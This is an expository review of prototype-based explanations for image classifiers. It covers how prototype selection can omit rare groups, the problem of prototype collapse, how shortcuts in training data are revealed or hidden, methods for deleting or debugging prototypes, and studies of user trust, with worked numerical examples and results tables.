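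In the same paper, the researchers also switched off attention heads (the components that carry information between words) that they had associated with particular neurons. The probability of the neuron's word fell further on prompts where the head had been active than on prompts where it had not. Measuring this change in the output gives evidence about what the model computes, which a list of top examples can't provide.

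## How does the training data decide which cases become prototypes?

A prototype display shows only a few examples of each class, so any selection procedure must omit nearly all the training data. Most procedures are designed to pick examples that can represent many others. These tend to be typical examples, which lie close to most of their class in the training data. A group that is rare in the data, such as young birds in a collection of mostly adults, may therefore get no prototype.

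### A small group and two prototypes

Suppose a class has 100 images, and a single feature describes each one. The feature is 0 in 45 images, 0.3 in another 45 and 1 in the last 10. A program has to choose two images as prototypes, and it minimises the total distance from every image to its nearest prototype. (Statisticians call this k-medoids.)

| Prototypes at | Cost of images at 0 | Cost of images at 0.3 | Cost of images at 1 | Total |
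|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 10 × 0.7 = 7 | 7 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 45 × 0.3 = 13.5 | 0 | 13.5 |
| 0.3 and 1 | 45 × 0.3 = 13.5 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 |

The program picks 0 and 0.3 as prototypes. The small group gets none, even though the two large groups are much more similar to each other than to the small one. With three prototypes, each group gets one and the loss falls to zero.

Leaving a group without a prototype increases the total distance by the group's size multiplied by its distance from the nearest prototype, so a rare group can still get a prototype if it is unusual enough. In this example, the small group would get one if it had 20 images instead of 10, or if its feature value were above 1.65. It would also get one if the program squared the distances, because leaving it out would then add 4.9 to the total, while leaving out a large group would add only 4.05. The same data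 can therefore produce different prototypes, depending on what the designer chose to minimise and how many prototypes they allowed.

### Matching the distribution of the data

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) proposed another objective in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* Their method, MMD-critic, chooses prototypes whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the data. It measures the mismatch with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For m prototypes z and n data points x,

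MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(zᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here k measures similarity. It equals 1 for identical points and approaches 0 for distant ones, and each sum runs over all pairs. The first term penalises prototypes that resemble each other, the middle term rewards prototypes that lie near many data points, and the last term depends only on the data. The program starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the data point that lowers MMD² the most, as *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes.

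The middle term favours common cases. For the same 100 images, if k(a, b) = exp(−3(a − b)²), prototypes at 0 and 0.3 give an MMD² of 0.016, while prototypes at 0 and 1 give 0.250. So the small group again gets neither of the first two prototypes.

The small group doesn't get the third prototype either. Adding an image from it would give an MMD² of 0.087, whereas adding a second image at 0.3 gives 0.023. Every prototype counts equally, so giving the small group one of three would represent it as a third of the class, when it is only a tenth. The small group gets its first prototype on the fifth pick.

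*SPOT* (2021) explains that MMD-critic gives each of its k prototypes a fixed weight of 1/k, while a later method, ProtoDash, learns the weights. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017), which introduced ProtoDash, requires only that the weights aren't negative. Three prototypes with weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 would reproduce the distribution of the 100 images exactly, and one of them would come from the small group. A display would then need to show the weights as well as the pictures, or a reader might think the three groups were equally common.

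### Criticisms

Kim and colleagues argued that prototypes alone rarely capture a complex set of data. MMD-critic therefore also picks "criticisms", which are data points that the prototypes represent badly. To find them, it uses a function that compares how crowded the data and the prototypes are around a point:

f(x) = average similarity of x to the data − average similarity of x to the prototypes

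A positive value means that the prototypes underrepresent the area around x. According to *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020), the criticisms are the data points with the largest values. With prototypes at 0 and 0.3, the function is −0.083 at 0, −0.065 at 0.3 and 0.086 at 1. The first criticism would therefore come from the small group that the prototypes left out.

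Jitkrittum (2017), in slides on *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, summarises prototypes as "majorities" and criticisms as "minorities". The similarity measure determines these minorities, and they may not match any group that people care about. A mislabelled or blurred photograph can be a criticism. If the measure depends mostly on lighting and background, members of a small ethnic group may be scattered among everyone else, so that none of them stands out.

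Some tasks call for examples that also set a class apart from others. *Comparative Document Summarisation via Classification* (2018) adds a second MMD term that favors prototypes unlike the documents in other groups. In its experiments, MMD-critic, which selects prototypes for each group separately, did considerably worse at showing how groups differ. ProtoPNet's training objective also combines closeness to one class with distance from the others.

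### How ProtoPNet's training objective favours common features

Chen and colleagues train ProtoPNet's encoder and prototypes by minimising

classification loss + λ₁ × Clst + λ₂ × Sep

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of two extra terms, the cluster cost and the separation cost:

Clst = average over images of (smallest d² between any patch of the image and any prototype of its own class)

Sep = −average over images of (smallest d² between any patch of the image and any prototype of another class)

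The cluster cost is low as long as one patch of each image is close to one prototype. Suppose a species has 30 training photographs, 27 of adults and three of juveniles. One prototype matches the beak, which looks much the same in all of them, at a squared distance of 0.05, so the average cost for the species is 0.05. Adding a second prototype that perfectly matched the adults' plumage would lower the average to 0.005, while one that perfectly matched the juveniles' plumage would lower it only to 0.045. Matching the adults' plumage reduces the cost nine times as much because it appears in nine times as many photographs.

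The separation cost can make a rare group even less likely to get a prototype. If the juveniles' streaked breast looks like that of another species, a prototype placed there will be close to patches of that species, which the objective penalises. The two costs are therefore lowest when prototypes represent features that are common within the class and absent from other classes.

The classification loss can work in the opposite direction, because it is high for images that the network gets badly wrong. If the network gave the correct species a probability of 0.95 for each adult and 0.05 for each juvenile, the three juveniles would contribute 9.0 to the total loss and the 27 adults only 1.4. Training would then strongly push the network to recognise juveniles. But the network could learn to do this without a juvenile prototype, if training changed the encoder so that some part of a juvenile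 produced nearly the same vector as the matching part of an adult.

A prototype of a rare feature could also be removed after training. Chen and colleagues found that when a prototype's nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes, it usually represents background, and their program can remove such prototypes automatically. If a feature appears in only three photographs, its prototype might be removed too, because the other nearest patches would have to come from different-looking birds, perhaps of other species.

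### Typical examples and human categories

People also organise categories around typical members. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. Karolczak and Stefanowski draw on her theory to argue that prototypes suit human reasoning. In their account, a person classifies an object by comparing it with a representative example that captures the category's central tendency. Doctors, for instance, compare a patient with a mental picture of how a disease typically presents.

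They add that without a prototype, people have to imagine one and often rely on biased assumptions, whereas an actual example ties the comparison to the data. This is an improvement only if the data are less biased than the person. If a hospital's records contain few women with a disease, the typical patient in those records will probably be a man, and seeing that example will give the doctor a reason to keep picturing a man. Prototypes seem plausible partly because people also think in terms of typical examples. This may also make omissions harder to notice, because people don't expect a typical example to cover unusual cases.

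### Which faces become prototypes?

*Pantypes* (Kjærsgaard, Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2024) provides the clearest evidence on omitted groups. It builds on ProtoVAE, a network that compares whole images with prototypes and uses a decoder to draw the prototypes. ProtoVAE's training already encourages variety by pushing each class's prototypes towards being orthonormal (length 1 and at right angles to each other, when measured from their average). But *Pantypes* points out that orthonormal prototypes can still occupy a small region of the latent space and leave sparse regions uncovered.

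They replaced this term with one that rewards volume. Two prototype vectors define a parallelogram, three define a slanted box, and the idea extends to more dimensions. The new term is 1 divided by that volume, averaged over the classes. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) enclose an area of 0.1, so the penalty is 10. The penalty is 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and about 0.11 for (3, 0) and (0, 3). Moving prototypes farther apart lowers the penalty even when they are already at right angles. The volume doesn't depend on how many images lie in each direction, so this term doesn't favour common cases.

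If the term is too strong, it pushes some prototypes outside the data. Kjærsgaard and colleagues suggest removing any prototype that isn't the best match for at least one training image. With handwritten digits, this removed one of the prototypes for 9, which people write in fewer ways than some other digits.

They then trained both networks on UTK Face, a set of about 20,000 face photographs labeled by sex and race. White men make up 23% of the people in it and Black women 9%. To measure the racial diversity of the prototypes, the researchers found the test photograph closest to each prototype and noted that person's race. They then calculated the entropy of the racial distribution, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of prototypes assigned to each race. The entropy is zero if all the prototypes represent one race and highest if every race has an equal share.

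| Measure (average of three runs) | ProtoVAE | With the volume term |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, everyone | 95.08% | 95.42% |
| Accuracy, White men | 96.35% | 95.21% |
| Accuracy, Black women | 91.67% | 94.90% |
| Accuracy gap, in points | 4.69 | 0.32 |
| Racial entropy of the prototypes | 1.26 | 1.43 |

If the logarithm is natural, these entropies correspond to about 3.5 and 4.2 equally represented races. The more varied prototypes came with a much smaller accuracy gap, mostly because accuracy for Black women rose by over three points. However, accuracy for White men fell by about one point.

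The experiment doesn't establish that the new prototypes caused the improvement, since the volume term also changes the encoder. It covers one dataset, and the accuracy comparison involves only two groups. Readers also can't tell from the entropy which races are missing, because its value would be the same if two races swapped their shares. Kjærsgaard and colleagues don't report the number of prototypes for each group, and their measure covers race but not sex, so it can't show whether any prototype represented a Black woman.

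They also warn that visual variety can differ from demographic variety. In uncropped photographs, background and pose may vary more than skin tone, so the volume term would spread the prototypes over backgrounds and poses. They used cropped and aligned faces to reduce this problem.

### Easy examples and central examples

Researchers who train models on small subsets of data, called coresets, also have to choose which examples to include. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang et al., 2025) compares ways of choosing these subsets on ten datasets. One of them, Waterbirds, contains land birds and water birds. In the training data, 95% of each kind appear against the matching background, so water birds on land and land birds on water are rare groups.

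One of their scores, EL2N, measures how wrong a trained model is about an example. With two classes, the score is about 0.14 if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and about 0.99 if it gives that class 0.3. Low-scoring examples are easy for the model. For another score, they cluster the images by their vectors from a pretrained encoder and measure each image's distance from the nearest cluster centre, so low-scoring images are typical of their cluster.

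Dharmasiri and colleagues chose 40% of each dataset, trained a new model on that portion, and recorded the model's accuracy on the group where it performed worst. The table shows results for five of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Random choice | Hardest (EL2N) | Easiest (EL2N) | Closest to a cluster centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 37.1% |
| Urbancars-C | 52.0% | 54.0% | 49.6% | 44.0% |
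| Metashift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% | 56.9% |
| Civilcomments | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% | 79.3% |
| CelebA (hair) | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 78.9% |

Choosing the easiest examples gave lower worst-group accuracy than choosing at random on all of the ten datasets except CelebA. Dharmasiri and colleagues attribute this mainly to the subsets leaving out rare groups, whose examples conflict with the usual pattern and so are harder for a model to learn.

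Distance from a cluster centre was a much poorer guide than EL2N to which examples were rare. To check the mix of groups directly, the researchers calculated how many times more common a feature, such as a water background, was in one class than in the whole subset, and took the highest ratio. A ratio of 1 means no association. On Waterbirds, 10% subsets chosen by distance had ratios of 1.89 to 2.00, close to the 1.87 of a random subset. On Urbancars-C, the ratios for distance were 1.92 to 1.93, compared with 1.92 for a random subset. With EL2N, the ratios ranged from 1.54 for the hardest examples to 2.0 for the easiest.

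Even so, training on the images closest to a cluster centre gave lower worst-group accuracy than training on randomly chosen images for eight of the ten datasets. This may be because the central images vary too little within each group, even when the groups appear in roughly their usual proportions.

These results are about which examples a model should train on, so they apply only indirectly to choosing examples to display. They do suggest that a display of cases that are easy for the model would tend to leave out rare groups. Choosing examples by typicality in a general-purpose latent space seems less likely to exclude these groups systematically, but a short display can still miss them even if the selection method preserves each group's share on average. If a group makes up 5% of a class, ten examples chosen at random have a 60% chance of including none of its members.

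### When several prototypes show the same thing

Most of a class's prototypes can also end up representing the same feature, a problem researchers call prototype collapse. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a bird class for which six of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes cover nearly identical wing patterns. ProtoPNet's cluster cost does nothing to prevent this, because once one wing prototype closely matches every photograph of a species, the other nine can duplicate it without raising the cost.

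*This Looks Distinctly Like That* gives a more general explanation based on neural collapse, a pattern earlier researchers observed late in classifier training. The vectors of images in the same class move closer together until they almost coincide with the class average. If the vectors for the parts of a bird do the same, prototypes that follow them will also end up in one place.

Its remedy, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), forces the prototypes of each class to be orthonormal throughout training, whereas ProtoVAE only penalises departures from orthonormality. AMP also learns how many prototypes each class needs, and it penalises prototypes that respond to the same area of an image. On bird photographs with a ResNet-50 encoder, AMP was 88.4% accurate, compared with 84.0% for ProtoPNet. AMP's consistency score, which measures how reliably a prototype lands on the same body part, was 76.8,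 compared with 56.0 for ProtoPNet. Without the orthonormal constraint, AMP's accuracy fell to 85.2% and its consistency to 65.0.

The constraint evidently helps, but consistency is an indirect test of collapse, since a network with ten beak prototypes could still be perfectly consistent. Orthonormal vectors also don't guarantee different pictures. If all the parts of a bird had the same vector, each prototype would respond equally to every part, whatever the angles between the prototypes. This may be why AMP needs the extra penalty on overlapping areas.

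Lin and Wright measure redundancy more directly, using labels for 15 bird parts. Their coverage score combines the share of prototypes that land on a labelled part with the share of parts that have a prototype. If five of ten prototypes fell on the background and the other five covered three parts, the shares would be 0.5 and 0.2, and coverage would be 0.29. Their diversity score falls when prototypes on the same part overlap, or when most prototypes fall on a few parts.

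Their own network, DAPL, has ten attention heads, each of which combines information from across the image differently. Each species has ten prototypes, one per head. A second version also uses outlines of the birds during training to discourage matches with the background.

| Network | Diversity | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.152 | 0.443 | 76.13% |
| ProtoPShare | 0.184 | 0.594 | 74.40% |
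| PixPNet | 0.450 | 0.250 | 76.68% |
| DAPL | 0.277 | 0.589 | 81.57% |
| DAPL with bird outlines | 0.427 | 0.596 | 81.69% |

The attention heads account for most of the improvement in coverage, and the outlines account for more than half of the improvement in diversity. PixPNet has the highest diversity but the lowest coverage, so the two scores need to be read together. Both scores also depend on where the network's maps place a match. Because attention lets each cell draw on the whole image, DAPL's maps may not reliably show which pixels produced a score.

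*OPAL* avoids extra training penalties by fixing the prototypes in advance, at right angles to each other. The prototypes also compete at every location in the image, where their scores must add up to 1, so two can't both respond strongly to the same spot. Training rewards the encoder for finding several pieces of evidence, because the network compares the resulting pattern with a target in which all the prototypes of the class are equally active. With three prototypes per class, an image that activated only one would have a similarity of 0.58 to the target, compared with 1 for an image that activated all three equally.

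All these remedies spread prototypes over different parts or places in an image, but they don't ensure that the prototypes come from different kinds of individual. A species could have separate prototypes for the beak, wing, crown, back and leg, and score high on both coverage and diversity, even if every prototype came from a picture of an adult male.

### Does leaving out a group make the explanation unfaithful?

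If the prototypes include only adult birds, they don't show how well the classifier performs on juveniles. A reader may still conclude from them that it can't recognise juveniles.

If the classifier recognises juveniles as well as adults, a display that shows only adults misrepresents it. In ProtoPNet, this could happen if the encoder gave a juvenile's beak almost the same vector as an adult's. One prototype would then match both, but projection would give it a single picture, most likely of an adult, because adults outnumber juveniles nine to one. The score would be faithful to the computation, but the picture would make the prototype seem narrower than it is. Showing several matching patches, as ProtoConcepts does, could correct this impression without changing any predictions. When examples are chosen from the data alone, readers can't infer anything about the classifier from the absence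 of juveniles.

If the classifier often gets juveniles wrong, the same display may describe it correctly, because the network may have no prototype that juveniles match well. Adding a picture of a juvenile would then make the explanation less faithful, even though the display would look more representative. To fix this gap, an engineer would have to change the network, for example by collecting more photographs of juveniles or by training with a volume term. The face experiment partly fits this pattern, since ProtoVAE had both less varied prototypes and lower accuracy for Black women. But it still classified more than nine in ten of them correctly, and the accuracy figures don't show which prototypes their photographs matched.

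Telling these cases apart requires testing the classifier on the missing group. Criticisms can suggest where to look, and *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* proposes using them to examine how a model behaves on both typical and atypical examples. A display could show each criticism with the model's prediction for it. But a single correct prediction wouldn't show that the model handles the whole group well, and to measure its accuracy on the group, someone would have to label which images belong to it.

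## When the data contain a shortcut, do prototypes reveal it or hide it?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere, such as a hospital tag that appears mainly on the X-rays of sick patients. ProtoPNet's training favours features that are common in one class and absent from the others, as shortcuts often are. An engineer can find some shortcuts by looking through the prototypes, but others can ruin a classifier's accuracy without appearing in any prototype image.

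### Compression that the pictures don't show

JPEG compression shrinks an image file by discarding detail, which leaves faint artefacts. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random, compressed all the training photographs of those species to 20% quality, and left the other photographs alone. A similar difference could arise by accident in a dataset that combined pictures from two sources. The team then trained ProtoPNets with each of three encoders and tested every network both on photographs with the same 100 species compressed and on the original photographs.

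| Encoder | Ordinary training, original photographs | Shortcut in training, same species compressed | Shortcut in training, original photographs | Random compression in training, original photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

The artefacts made the task easier, because a network that detects them can narrow its choice to half of the species. Without them, accuracy fell by 31 to 36 points. The photographs of the 100 untouched species are the same in both tests, so the whole loss falls on the other 100. If accuracy was initially the same for both halves, it dropped from about 80% to between 9% and 18% on the affected species.

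The display didn't reveal this, because on compressed photographs the prototypes matched the parts of the bird that a person would expect. When Hoffmann and colleagues gave the network the uncompressed version of the same photograph, the score of the strongest prototype fell sharply, although a person could barely tell the two versions apart. In the photographs that the researchers examined more closely, different prototypes also moved to the top of the list.

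Each picture was accurate, since the prototype came from a bird's head and its vector matched a cell over the head in the new photograph. But the match depended partly on the compression, which a reader can't see from a cropped photograph of a head.

To remove the shortcut, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training photograph with 50% probability, regardless of species. Accuracy on the original photographs returned to about the level of ordinary training, and the similarity scores became much more stable, though not completely. An engineer would have to suspect compression before trying this fix. In the experiment, the drop in accuracy revealed the shortcut, but the researchers could measure that drop only because they had test photographs without the shortcut.

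### Shortcuts that appear among the prototypes

Prototypes have exposed several shortcuts in medical images. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, trained PIP-Net on a public collection of skin photographs with a well-known flaw. Half of the pictures of benign lesions include a coloured calibration patch, and none of the pictures of malignant lesions do.

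The researchers had outlines of the patches, so their program could check where each prototype matched. It counted a prototype as patch-related if at least 20% of its matches overlapped a patch. PIP-Net used 113 or 119 prototypes (the paper gives both figures), and 43 of them were patch-related. To confirm that the network relied on these prototypes, Nauta and colleagues tested it on images of malignant lesions with patches pasted in. They then set the weights of the 43 prototypes to zero, without retraining, and repeated the tests.

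| Test photographs | Accuracy, original network | Accuracy, patch prototypes switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Benign, with a patch | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Benign, without a patch | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Malignant | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with a patch pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |

A coloured sticker near the lesion would have led the original network to call most cancers benign, a problem not visible in its overall accuracy of 94.1%. Switching off the prototypes nearly eliminated the problem and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. In benign photographs with a sticker, the network then found an average of 2.6 relevant prototypes instead of 13.6, but these were almost always enough for the right answer.

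This was a favourable test because Nauta and colleagues knew about the patches in advance. They found a second shortcut by looking through the prototypes of a network trained on hip X-rays from a Dutch hospital. Of the 42 prototypes that counted towards "fracture", 20 matched only one kind of view, which staff take in the emergency room when a patient can't move. Immobile patients often have a broken hip, so a network can use the view to predict a fracture without detecting the break. When the researchers switched off these prototypes, the network gave both classes a score of zero for roughly half of the images with that view, which suggests it had been classifying those patients by the view alone.

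Prototypes also exposed mistakes in the data. One prototype for ankle fractures matched plaster casts and splints, which appear in follow-up visits that the hospital had meant to exclude. Another matched metal in a hand X-ray labeled "normal". PIP-Net learns its first set of prototypes without labels, so some of them show patterns that don't affect the final classification, such as text in the corner of a scan. A reader has to check a prototype's weight before treating the prototype as evidence of a shortcut.

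Ordinary photographs contain shortcuts too. In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, Bontempelli and colleagues (2022) looked for bird species that ProtoPNet recognised partly by their surroundings. They trained one network on whole photographs and another on birds with the background removed, then tested both on birds pasted onto other species' backgrounds. For the five species with the largest gap between the two networks' test results, some prototypes showed branches or sky instead of any part of a bird. The researchers chose the worst-affected species, so the result doesn't show how common background prototypes are.

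### A biased model can have a faithful explanation

When an explanation gives a calibration chart as the reason for calling a mole benign, it is faithful, because adding a chart does change the network's answer. A user may think the explanation is wrong, but the fault is in the model, and fixing it means changing the model or its data. Replacing the chart in the display with a picture of the mole would make the explanation less faithful, even though it would look more sensible.

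A prototype explanation can also make a network appear to have a bias that it doesn't have. ProtoTree's enlarged maps, for example, misplaced many of its patches in the background, and an engineer who trusted them might have retrained the network unnecessarily.

To tell these cases apart, someone has to measure the bias without relying on the explanation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, do this with a "spurious score". They take inputs that lack the shortcut and that the model doesn't assign to the shortcut's class, add the shortcut, and count how many switch to that class:

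spurious score = (number that switch to the shortcut's class) / (number of inputs tested)

They treat a model as relying on a shortcut if its score is above 0.85, and as normal if its scores are below 0.1 for every class and shortcut they test. Nauta and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of this score for PIP-Net. The original network recognised 67.0% of malignant lesions without a patch and 9.1% with one, so at least 86% of those it had recognised switched to "benign". After the correction, the figures were 69.3% and 65.7%, which gives a score of about 0.05 if no lesion switched the other way. By this standard, the network went from relying on the shortcut to normal.

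A prototype can also respond to a shortcut that the model doesn't need. Gautam and colleagues put a yellow square on half of their training signs, and all ten stop-sign prototypes responded to it. Yet the network recognised 94.6% of stop signs without the square, so it would be wrong to conclude from the maps that it couldn't recognise a plain stop sign.

The network in the compression experiment was badly biased. Its display showed the scores and matching regions correctly but left out the property that revealed the bias, so the experiment doesn't fit neatly into either category.

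### Does deleting a prototype remove the shortcut?

Switching off 43 prototypes worked for PIP-Net, but the same approach failed in another version of the stop-sign experiment, in which Gautam and colleagues put the yellow square on every stop sign in the training set. The resulting ProtoPNet recognised 100% of test signs with the square but only 6.5% of those without it.

None of the ten enlarged maps clearly marked the square, though two seemed to mark part of it. Deleting those two prototypes cut accuracy on signs with the square to 21.6%, which suggested that the researchers had found the shortcut. They then retrained the last layer, which changes only the weights on the remaining eight prototypes. Accuracy on signs with the square rose to 88.8%, while accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2%. The remaining prototypes must have encoded the square as well, and the retraining gave them more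 influence.

Several differences could explain why deletion worked for PIP-Net. Nauta and colleagues used outlines of the patches to find every prototype that often matched one, whereas Gautam and colleagues had to guess from blurred maps. PIP-Net's training also encourages each prototype to represent a separate visual concept. Perhaps most importantly, half of the benign skin photographs had no patch, so the network had to learn other evidence for "benign". When every stop sign has a yellow square, a network can recognize stop signs without learning much else about them. Nauta and colleagues also didn't retrain the last layer after the deletion. Retraining it on the same photographs could have made the network rely on the patches again through another prototype.

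Gautam and colleagues concluded that deletion was not a workable fix for ProtoPNet. They instead proposed cleaning the data, using the ten prototypes' relevance maps to separate the images with the square from those without it.

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, made the shift of influence from one prototype to another part of their method. Their program, Proto-RSet, keeps the encoder and prototypes fixed and considers every set of final weights that performs nearly as well on the training data as the best set. If w* is the best set of weights and ℓ* its training loss, the loss for other weights w is approximately

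ℓ(w) ≈ ℓ* + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. When a user deletes a prototype, the program looks for weights that give it zero influence and keep the loss below a chosen limit. If there are none, it tells the user that the prototype can't be removed.

Suppose two prototypes usually respond to the same images, and each has a best weight of 1. H might then have 1s on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Setting the first weight to zero would raise the loss by 0.5 if the second weight stayed at 1, but by only 0.095 if the second weight rose to 1.9. If the prototypes responded to unrelated things, H would have 0 in place of 0.9, and no change in the second weight could compensate for losing the first. With a limit of 0.2, the program would allow the deletion only in the first case.

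The program can therefore delete a prototype most easily when another one carries the same information. If that information is a shortcut, the network may keep using it through a prototype that shows a different picture. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' bird networks, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that they describe as fairly different.

To test Proto-RSet on a planted shortcut, researchers added a coloured square to the training photographs of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species. They then asked 31 people recruited online to delete every prototype that focused entirely on a square. Participants deleted 81 prototypes on average, in about 34 minutes. Validation accuracy fell by 0.5 points, compared with 6.4 points when the researchers deleted the same prototypes without adjusting the other weights.

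People with no special training can evidently find coloured squares when told to look for them. The number of deletions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 45, so participants may have disagreed about which prototypes qualified. The deletions did little harm to accuracy, but the change in accuracy doesn't show whether the remaining prototypes still responded to the squares.

Donnelly and colleagues also examined a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven types. They considered 10 of its 21 prototypes suspect, because each either highlighted an area outside the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Proto-RSet removed nine of these, and test accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. It blocked the removal of the tenth. When the researchers removed all ten anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

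They present the refusal as a useful warning that the data conflict with the user's request. It could equally mean that the network depends on a shortcut. Removing a real shortcut should make a model worse on data that contain it, so a rule that protects performance on the training data will tend to protect the shortcut too. The fall in test accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right if the test photographs contain the same shortcut. Photographs from another clinic would be a better test.

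### Training the network to forget a shortcut

Bontempelli and colleagues' method, ProtoPDebug, changes the prototypes themselves instead of just their weights. It shows a user each prototype with the training images that activate it most. If the user marks a match as a shortcut, the program cuts out the highlighted region and adds it to a list of forbidden patches. Training then continues with an additional penalty:

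forgetting penalty = average over classes of (highest similarity between any of the class's prototypes and any patch forbidden for that class)

The penalty remains during later training, which discourages the network from relearning the shortcut. A second term can reward prototypes for staying close to patches the user has approved.

In their first test, Bontempelli and colleagues planted coloured squares in the training photographs of three out of five bird species. After one correction for each square, ProtoPDebug matched a ProtoPNet trained on clean photographs. An earlier method that penalises prototypes for matching irrelevant pixels didn't reach that level, even with hand-marked outlines for every training image. Each correction forbids a patch, which is more informative than an outline because it applies to every photograph in which the square appears.

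Natural backgrounds took longer to correct. When the user rejected a prototype showing branches, the network learned one showing a chain that also appeared with that species. After two rounds of corrections, the user accepted all the prototypes. The average F1 score (which combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds) rose from 0.56 to 0.62, although the score for one of the five species fell slightly. The share of the prototypes' activation that fell on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.88.

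The researchers also applied ProtoPDebug to chest X-rays, to separate patients with COVID-19 from people with no disease. They rejected prototypes that matched obviously irrelevant areas, such as arms, elbows and the space outside the body. The prototypes looked much better afterwards, and F1 on scans from other collections rose from 0.26 to 0.54, but the network was still barely usable. If these figures are averages over the two classes, as in the paper's first experiment, a program that called every scan positive would also score about 0.26, and random guessing would score about 0.49.

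Bontempelli and colleagues also switched off ProtoPNet's projection step for all the networks in their experiments, after noticing that it tended to pull prototypes towards a shortcut when the data contained one. This may be because a coloured square produces nearly the same vector in every image, so a patch of it is often near the prototype. Switching projection off affects faithfulness because the pictures are then only stand-ins for the prototypes, as in proto-lm.

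### Which shortcuts do the pictures miss?

Prototypes may expose shortcuts that are visible, recognisable and confined to a small area, such as a calibration chart, and miss those that are spread across the image or too faint to see, such as compression. This would explain the results, but the two experiments also used different networks and images, and other cases fit the explanation less well.

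A prototype may not reveal a shortcut clearly even when the shortcut is visible and confined to one part of the image. In a standard collection of photographs, between 15% and 20% of the horse pictures carry a photographer's watermark. Gautam and colleagues found a ProtoPNet prototype whose enlarged map covered the lower left corner of one of these pictures, where the watermark lies over grass. A reader couldn't tell from the map whether the network had used the text or the grass. Relevance propagation marked the text, as it had marked the yellow square.

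The emergency-room view shows that a shortcut doesn't have to be confined to one part of an image. No single object in the X-ray identifies the view, although the edge of the bed is visible in some images. Twenty prototypes matched only images of this kind, which was the clue to the shortcut. To see the pattern, a reader had to look at whole X-rays, not just the matching patches, and know when the hospital takes that view.

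Users may recognise what a prototype shows but still be unsure what role it plays. The most important hip prototype for "fracture" lies at the joint between the thigh bone and its socket, often a little above the break. Nauta and colleagues suggest that it may respond to white lines caused by arthritis and loss of bone, which become more common with age and make fractures more likely. These lines could be sound medical evidence or a proxy for the patient's age.

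Adebayo and colleagues tested more directly whether a shortcut's visibility matters, though they explained ordinary networks rather than prototype networks. They planted three shortcuts in X-rays and dog photographs: a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. The explanations were heatmaps, scores for human-defined concepts, and lists of the training examples that most influenced an output. When the researchers knew which shortcut to look for, the heatmaps and concept scores detected the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. When the shortcut was unknown, none of the three types detected it conclusively.

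They then asked 200 people to judge whether a dog classifier was fit for use, and told only some of them about possible shortcuts. Among those who weren't told, no explanation helped people notice that the model relied on a shortcut. Among those who were told, only the concept scores helped, and only when the shortcut was visible. Noticing a shortcut therefore depended on both its visibility and knowing what to look for. In most cases where prototypes helped reveal a shortcut, people already had a good idea of what they might find.

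When an explanation is a list of training examples, Adebayo and colleagues recommend starting from an input that contains the suspected shortcut, because an input without it may not bring up the relevant examples. Even this may not be enough if the shortcut is as hard to see as image compression, because the user would see only birds in the examples. The user would have to compare the network's scores on the same photograph with and without compression, as Hoffmann and colleagues did.

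## Do people trust prototype explanations when the model is wrong?

In Adebayo and colleagues' study, people rarely noticed a shortcut that nobody had warned them about. Most users face the simpler decision of whether to accept a prediction. Over-trust means accepting a wrong prediction, or crediting a model with reasons it doesn't use. Researchers studying prototype explanations have measured three different outcomes, and they often treat one as evidence of another.

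A classifier might mistake a Brewer's sparrow for a clay-colored sparrow and show a user two matching heads as its explanation. The user may like the explanation because the heads look alike, believe the prediction, or be able to predict how the classifier will label the next photograph. Each can happen without the others. An expert birdwatcher could predict the classifier's answers perfectly and still reject this one, and a beginner could accept it despite finding the display confusing. Only a test of belief shows whether people accept wrong predictions. Testing whether people can predict the classifier's answers helps to show whether they understand its reasons, because someone who has the reasons wrong should often guess the answers wrong too.

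### What people believed about birds

The best-known evidence on belief comes from *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), which reports 19 studies of 50 people each, run on an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The studies compared two prototype methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with two that produce heatmaps. Grad-CAM marks the regions that contributed most to an ordinary network's prediction, and BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the image. All four explained predictions about bird photographs, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

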